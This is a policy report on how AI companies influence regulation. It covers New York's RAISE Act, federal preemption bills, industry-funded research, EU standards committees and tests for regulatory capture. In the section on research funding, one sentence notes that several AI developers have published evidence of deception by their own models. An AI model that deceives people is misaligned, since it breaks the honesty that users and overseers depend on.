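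The American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, instead wanted RAISE to look more like California's law, according to David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*.

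In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiating with legislators, she signed RAISE that month and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table compares the California and New York bills. The main sources for New York are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which is the bill as passed, and *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide to the final text.

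| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | At least one frontier model, and more than $100 million spent on computing to train such models | Same as SB 53 |
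| Duty not to release dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to hire outside auditors | Yes, every year | No | No | No |
| Duty to report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
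| Firms' positions | Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count as compliance | NetChoice and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto; Tech:NYC wanted a text closer to SB 53 | Tech:NYC thanked Hochul for the December deal |

The table shows no audit duty in RAISE as passed because the bill that legislators approved in June contains none. Cooley lists an audit duty among the provisions that the amendments removed, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in earlier drafts, so Hochul's rewrite cannot have removed it. The drafts from before the June vote are the place to look for industry's influence on the audit clause.

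### Did Hochul give the industry what it wanted?

The final law matches Tech:NYC's request closely on the threshold and the release ban. The original bill would have covered any company that had spent enough on training, even if it sold nothing. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that reportedly trains large models without earning revenue. The original bill also covered some small models trained on the output of a frontier model, a method the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used, but the final law dropped that clause.

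Hochul gave a different reason for the changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That could explain why she removed the release ban, since companies and courts could disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable risk". It does not explain why she cut the maximum fines by 90%, because a limit of $10 million is specific. A wish to match California explains both changes better.

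Dayen points out that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, had also held one, which raised $250,000. A spokesperson for Hochul told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. One person who had read Hochul's proposal suspected that a super PAC's attack on Bores had scared the governor.

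Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association preferred some of RAISE's original wording to California's. If they are right, Hochul was not simply following the association's wishes. But the sources had an interest in making her look extreme, and Tech:NYC declined to comment.

Legislators recovered some of what Hochul had removed. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which applies as soon as a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also obtained a new office to oversee developers. The final law favors the bill's sponsors more than Hochul's proposal did, but its changes to the bill they passed in June mostly favor the industry. The June bill is the better baseline for measuring lobbying after the vote,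 because it would have become law if Hochul had signed it unchanged.

Copying California also made parts of the law stricter. RAISE originally defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version lowers the casualty threshold to about 50. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, explains that it also drops language that would have made it harder to hold a developer responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

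Unlike regulators under California's law, the new office can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, so companies that were content with the March text still have a reason to lobby the office.

### Four attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote was a serious defeat for the firms that wanted preemption, but fewer senators opposed the idea than the count suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Later that year Congress also left a moratorium out of its annual defence bill.

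President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order did not claim to repeal any state laws.

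Such threats can work before any court rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before a court had decided either case, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

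In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed them the same day. The recommendations had no legal force and did not bring any bill close to passing.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the affected laws included a California rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

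Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, by which it meant turning the best state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop the ban on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much.

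### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties, each adding to the one below:

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
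- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

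The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines for most violations could reach $1 million per day. In several ways, the bill is tougher than SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. It also comes closer to covering companies that spend heavily but sell little, though a company with no revenue would still be exempt from the audit.

In return, the July version offered developers much of what they had wanted from preemption. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary named SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets. States would have kept their general laws, protections for children, and rules for businesses and people who use AI.

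Critics of the June draft seem to have influenced this narrower clause. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser praised the narrower preemption and the audits, and said the sponsors had improved the proposal after "substantial engagement and feedback". Some of the critics had industry connections. Carson, for example, had co-founded the Anthropic-backed group Public First, so the dispute was partly between AI companies.

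On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would spare state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The July version would probably have invalidated the Massachusetts evaluation clause, because the clause requires hiring outside evaluators. The clause could survive under the November version if it counted as more protective.

Some of these comparisons would be easy for courts or regulators. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. It would be much harder to compare a continuous federal assessment with a state evaluation every four months that examined different dangers. The result would depend heavily on who made the comparison, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

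The change came two weeks after Democrats won the House, which gave Trahan more leverage in negotiations. The timing suggests that the election led to the change but does not prove it, and advocates had also spent months asking for a floor.

Congress has made little progress since. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in early September. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

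### Connecticut and the $600 billion estimate

CCIA also failed to stop SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut, in 2026. It opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, warning that the bill could create "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

Lamont clearly refused CCIA's request for a veto, but some of the industry's objections may already have shaped SB 5. He had resisted similar bills in 2024 and 2025, and neither became law, so legislators who wanted his signature had a reason to write a bill he could accept. Measuring that influence would require comparing SB 5 with the earlier bills.

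CCIA's main economic argument for preemption is a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that, or 94%, would be extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without those laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and so pay more tax.

The federal government collects about 17 cents in tax for each dollar of national output, so to collect an extra $561 billion it would need the economy to produce about $3.3 trillion more over the decade. That is $330 billion a year, or roughly 1% of American output. The estimate therefore assumes that state AI laws would otherwise make the whole economy about 1% smaller.

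Wagener's estimate seems high. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. The number of laws is also a poor measure of their cost. A law against fake videos of election candidates would hardly slow a factory's adoption of AI, while one strict rule on automated hiring might affect thousands of employers. If state laws slowed adoption only a tenth as much as Wagener assumed, the extra tax revenue would be closer to $56 billion, and the total savings about $95 billion.

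The estimate is also a poor argument for July's FRONTIER Act, because it covers state AI laws in general and the Act would have displaced only certain safety duties for developers of the largest models. Most businesses that adopt AI do not train such models. The figure measures federal savings, so it leaves out the value of any harm that state laws might prevent. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and no independent source has produced a comparable one.

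### One national rule or many

The industry has a better argument for preemption than this estimate. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so one state's strict rule can affect people everywhere. If a state banned a model until a state evaluator approved it, the developer might delay the release nationwide, even in states whose voters wanted it sooner. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons that a state evaluator would lack when judging whether a model could help someone build one.

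Companies also face costs when rules differ, even if none of the rules is very strict. They must track deadlines, file separate reports and pay lawyers in each state. California's legislators accepted part of this argument when they passed SB 53, which prevents the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

State officials reply that the differences are small so far. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) emphasises how closely the two states' laws agree. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in imminent danger, can meet both states' deadlines. Two states' rules are incompatible only if one requires what the other forbids, and this is not true of the California and New York laws. The frontier laws also spare small companies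 most of the work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly.

The states' other argument is that Congress might preempt their laws without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium would have done so for ten years. RAISE's sponsors, Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, told Transformer that they would prefer a federal law, but Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists," and Gounardes doubted that Congress could pass one.

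The FRONTIER Act supports their case. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and much the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office presented the earlier draft as a way to extend state rules nationwide. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, federal legislators would have had far fewer working examples to copy.

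## Checking who supplies the research, evidence and technical standards

Companies influence AI rules by supplying information as well as by making requests. For example, CCIA's $600 billion estimate reached policymakers as economic analysis, although CCIA is a trade association that wanted preemption. Officials did not build the technology they regulate, so they depend on studies, comments, testimony and technical standards from other people, many of whom work for AI companies or receive money from them.

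### Steering regulators through what they read

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulation by supplying excessive information. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit how much anyone may send. A company can follow a long technical comment with letters, phone calls, meetings, memoranda and, once the agency has issued the rule, petitions to reconsider it. Groups with less money eventually stop reading, and the agency hears mainly from those who can afford to continue.

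Suppose companies file 3,000 pages on a proposed rule for testing AI models, and a consumer group has one engineer who can check 30 pages a day. She would need 100 working days, but a 60-day comment period contains only about 43, so more than half of the pages would go unchecked even if she did nothing else.

This can work without anyone pressuring an official. Wagner argues that it can happen even to officials determined to resist special interests, and even when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. But Wagner's main examples are American pollution rules, so the theory needs separate testing for AI.

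A developer can also mislead a regulator with accurate results by choosing which ones to submit. For example, it could run 20 safety tests and submit only the five most reassuring results.

### What 2,664 public comments show

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in public comments to US agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. After removing comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), supplementary attachments and near-identical campaign letters, they had 2,664 comments left.

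The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the annotated citations, depending on the type.

Longer comments usually cite more sources, so a simple count would mostly measure length. The researchers therefore used a regression to compare comments of equal length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The table shows the resulting ratios and the number of sources they imply for a comment of typical length.

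| Commenter | Sources cited | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited research about as often as businesses did but cited more than three times as many legal sources. This suggests that companies may leave some of the legal argument to their associations.

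In these results, companies' comments cite less technical literature than other people's comments do. This counts against a simple version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical literature.

Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work either. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

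Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research (75 of 117) and 39% of universities' citations to theirs. This is only a mild reason for concern, because AI researchers routinely release preprints and the study found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited preprints overall. Universities cited their own research most often, according to Tran and colleagues' table. It made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. The paper's text instead says that businesses did so most often.

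The study is much weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about total volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. If a company sends 60 pages with 20 citations and a university sends 10 pages with 8, the university cites more per page, but the company has given the agency six times as much to read.

Citations also miss information that only a company has. A developer describing an unpublished test of its own model may have nothing to cite, and outsiders may be unable to check its claims. The study also does not cover phone calls and meetings, or measure whether any comment changed an official's mind. Many of the dockets have not yet led to a regulation.

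A comment can be one-sided however many citations it has. Citation counts are therefore a poor basis for Tran and colleagues' description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the choices open to officials.

Tran and colleagues review earlier research, which gives mixed evidence on whether comments matter. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

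### Who pays for the research?

Academic research is not always independent of the industry, because technology companies pay for some of it. Critics often compare this with the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954 American cigarette makers promised to fund research into smoking and health, but much of the work they paid for, though respectable science, had little bearing on whether cigarettes were dangerous.

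The tobacco industry also had ties to scientists who wrote directly about the dangers of smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94% of those by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's in "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021). At four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. The two industries have funded academics in similar ways, but they have not necessarily behaved equally badly. Cigarette makers denied harms that their own scientists knew about, whereas several AI developers have published evidence of deception by their own models.

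The tobacco case also shows that funding can do two kinds of damage. It can bias a study's results, as it probably did in the reviews of passive smoking, or it can change which questions researchers study, even if every result is sound.

Suppose 20 good studies ask whether AI tutors raise test scores, and another 20 ask whether the tutors make pupils less able to work alone. A company then funds 60 more good studies of test scores. A regulator who reads them all will find 80 studies about a possible benefit and 20 about a possible harm. Repeating the studies would confirm their results but wouldn't correct the imbalance.

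Recent studies measure the amount and direction of industry funding better than they measure whether it biases results. Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers were also more likely to become highly cited, and they increasingly cited one another. Companies may choose to fund the strongest researchers, so these citation patterns do not show that funding increased citations.

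Evidence on disclosure is more worrying, although it comes from research on social media. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the social media studies in top journals had industry ties that researchers should have disclosed, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these studies did not mention the ties. Studies with industry ties also paid less attention to the effects of platform-wide features. This is consistent with the concern that industry influences which questions researchers study, but companies may also prefer to work with people who were already interested in other subjects.

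Neither study showed that companies' money had changed a result. Medicine has better evidence on that point. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The effect may not be the same size in AI research, but evidently a study can be well conducted without being neutral.

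Companies can also affect results without paying researchers, by controlling the system being studied. In 2023 academics working with Meta reported on an experiment that compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one around the 2020 US election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later showed that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the usual feed contained less misinformation than normal. AI researchers face the same problem whenever a developer can change a model during testing.

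Disclosure and repeated studies can help expose biased results. Correcting an imbalance in which questions get studied requires funding for neglected subjects from a source that does not benefit from their neglect.

### How a technical standard gets legal force

In Europe, company employees help to write part of the rulebook itself. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable data and human oversight, among other things, but leaves many details to "harmonised standards". A standard goes through four steps:

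1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write it.
2. Experts appointed through national standards bodies draft it in the organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21.
3. The public can comment on the draft, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

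After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their own method is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

Some of the missing details are value judgements. Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female ones. A standard could set a maximum gap, or just require the company to measure the gap and record its response. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma for standards bodies, which may lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves but may never get people with conflicting interests to agree on an answer.

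### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

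The group identified only 11 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, about 8% of the total, and more than half of the corporate representatives were European. Its numbers therefore do not show that large American technology companies make up most of the committee.

However, a count of members misses some of the largest firms' advantages. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position their national body had agreed. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager.

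CEN and CENELEC defended the process in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They pointed to the public comment period and the formal vote, and said they had told the public more about AI standards than usual. Their efforts include a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But their rules keep working documents confidential.

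The European Commission, which forwarded this reply, cited a March 2025 questionnaire that found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count.

The two results may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample were counted as independents, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%. Both results are uncertain. The committee had more than 200 experts, so the campaigners missed many of them, and a consultant has more reason than a civil servant to advertise membership on LinkedIn. Outsiders cannot check how many people answered the questionnaire, because its results are on an internal platform.

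A public list of experts' employers and consultants' clients would settle much of this. The Commission does not have one, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not justify hiding who employs the participants.

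Campaigners complain about the committees, and *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also reports an imbalance of participation and influence on them. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he is unlikely to oppose the industry. But the paper is especially concerned about costs for start-ups, which have their own reasons to object to larger companies' influence.

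### Does the Commission's review work?

The Commission has rejected at least one standard that large companies reportedly wanted. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, did not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard, and an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed for Europe to use it.

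The dispute delayed work on that subject by more than a year. Delays to the standards later became the official reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so companies could gain time even if they lost the argument about the text. Some people the campaigners interviewed suspected companies of causing delays deliberately, but the report offers no proof.

Small businesses and civil society have some influence too. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the EU helps pay for consumer, environmental and trade-union representatives. But these groups have no vote on the final text, and the European Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

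On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, which at least partly supports the campaigners' position on secrecy.

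### Think tanks and congressional witnesses

Think tanks turn research into proposals that legislators can use, and many depend on corporate donors. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn, a critic of technology monopolies, and his team, shortly after Lynn praised an EU fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google played a part, but even if it didn't, other staff who wanted to criticise a donor may not have been reassured.

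Political loyalties also affect which evidence think tanks use. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Alexander Furnas and others examined congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Of the scientific papers these groups cited, only 5% were cited by both sides. A legislator who reads several think tanks from one side may therefore see little of the research that the other side uses.

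Congressional hearings give companies a more public way to supply evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The paper's witness list does not support "overwhelmingly", because it classifies only eight of the 21 witnesses purely as industry, and three of those ran small companies working on deepfakes. The total rises to ten if it includes the academics Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom the list also links to industry, but both had called for a pause in AI development.

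Leach has better evidence that senators repeated companies' claims and dropped the caveats. In the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Another of Leach's examples, presented as a case of senators taking up an industry idea, is weaker. Nvidia's William Dally told senators in the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image in the first. Booker could have heard the idea elsewhere, but not from Dally's testimony.

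### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also affect the supply of evidence by making it harder to criticise them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its court case with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company's restructuring.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August 2025. Encode was then campaigning for California's SB 53. According to Calvin, OpenAI asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about OpenAI's restructuring.

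OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's side. The company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Encode's funding, because Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It is a much weaker justification for requesting messages about SB 53, a separate matter. It also applies less well to the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief.

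The subpoenas did not silence Encode, and SB 53 became law. But a large company can pay for a legal dispute far more easily than a group with a few employees. Other critics may have decided to say less, and they would have had little reason to announce it.

### A checklist for policy evidence

- **Money and jobs.** Look up who paid for the work and who employs the authors. If a consultant wrote it, look for the clients.
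- **The convenient answer.** Work out which result would have helped the funder. A finding that hurts the funder's interests is usually more credible than one that helps them.
- **Original sources.** Trace each important number back to where it first appeared. Five reports that repeat one company's estimate provide only one piece of evidence.
- **Access.** Find out who controlled the data or the AI model, and whether they could change it during the study or prevent publication.
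- **Missing questions.** Write down what a person harmed by the technology would want to know, then check how much of it the evidence covers.
- **Missing people.** See who is absent from the count, such as committee members without a LinkedIn profile or companies that met officials privately.
- **The argument itself.** Check the reasoning and the data even if the author has an obvious interest. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it does not make the claim false.

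## Deciding whether influence amounts to capture

Lobbying budgets, legal text that matches a firm's proposals, and industry-funded studies can show that AI firms influenced a rule, but they are not enough to establish capture, because a firm may persuade legislators to make a change that benefits everyone.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a result or process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Wei and colleagues adapted earlier definitions for AI and also require that the policy outcome goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced it. Both definitions exclude bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies helped to write.

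### Five questions

The two definitions suggest a practical test:

1. **What did the public interest require?** Answer this before checking who won, and make the answer specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong.
2. **What did the firms want?** Use documents that they wrote before the decision.
3. **Did the outcome move towards the firms and away from the public interest?** Compare it with the previous law or draft.
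4. **How could the firms have caused the change?** Look for a particular meeting, donation, threat, job offer or study.
5. **Would it probably have happened anyway?** List the other causes and check whether they explain the details.

The public interest is the hardest of these to establish. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, some of which conflict. Carpenter and Moss do not say whether voters or economists should define the public interest, but they insist that anyone alleging capture must state and defend a view of it. "AI should benefit everyone" is too vague to test. A much better view is that the state should hear about a dangerous incident in time to warn hospitals, because an investigator could find out how long a warning takes and whether a 15-day reporting deadline is too long.

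Carpenter and Moss accept that their demand for proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. That may be right for regulation in general, but their standard is especially hard to meet for cultural capture, where officials come to share an industry's outlook without any request that a researcher could find. An investigator who cannot answer all five questions can still report a narrower but useful finding, such as "the firms asked for this change and benefited from it".

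### Why a match proves so little

Almost every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, will therefore almost certainly find some.

Inferring capture from who benefits can mislead, as a case from early radio shows. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to make more frequencies available for broadcasting. Existing stations benefited, and later scholars treated the decision as a classic example of capture. According to Moss and Carpenter, when Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the case, they found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, since it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

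Even a frank private letter may be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. The letter records Olney's prediction, not what the commission later did, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. An email in which an AI lobbyist boasted of controlling a regulator would similarly be good evidence of intent but poor evidence that the lobbyist had succeeded.

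Legislators can also make a regulator favour industry without the industry's help. Many people saw the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, as captured. Christopher Carrigan found that industry did influence it, but that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it in the industry's direction by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile. An agency told both to promote AI exports and to restrain dangerous models might favour developers for the same reason.

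### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. A rule has benefits *B*, costs *K* and a loss from capture *C*. If any positive net benefit makes it worth keeping, capture is strong when *C* is greater than *B* − *K*.

The strength of capture in this sense differs from the amount of industry influence. Suppose an audit rule has benefits of $1 billion and costs of $300 million. If lobbying destroyed $600 million of the benefits, the rule would still have a net benefit of $100 million, so the capture would be weak despite the firms' enormous influence. Another rule might have benefits of $310 million and the same costs. Lobbying that removed only $20 million of those benefits would leave the public $10 million worse off than with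 no rule, so the capture would be strong.

Repeal is often the wrong remedy even for strong capture. Firms may have weakened a rule until it only creates paperwork, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Repealing it would give those firms the rest of what they wanted. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government replaced the Minerals Management Service and kept regulating offshore drilling.

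The formula also needs adjusting for AI, where many of the alleged lobbying victories are laws that never passed. In these cases there is no rule to repeal, so the useful comparison is between the current situation and the law that legislators would probably have adopted without the lobbying.

### What 17 experts could see

Campaign groups have produced much of the research on capture in AI policy, and academics have studied it through freedom-of-information requests, interviews and news coverage. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024. They recruited the experts through professional lists, internet searches and personal referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI.

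Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and "academic capture", in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, in ten. One interviewee described how a senior aide to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which then had two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

Interviews are good for discovering channels that leave no public record, but they cannot show how common each channel is or how well it works. Seventeen people chosen in this way do not represent all AI policy experts, and seeing the table may have led some of them to mention channels they would not have raised themselves. The interviews also included no developers' staff, who know what their companies asked for and which requests failed.

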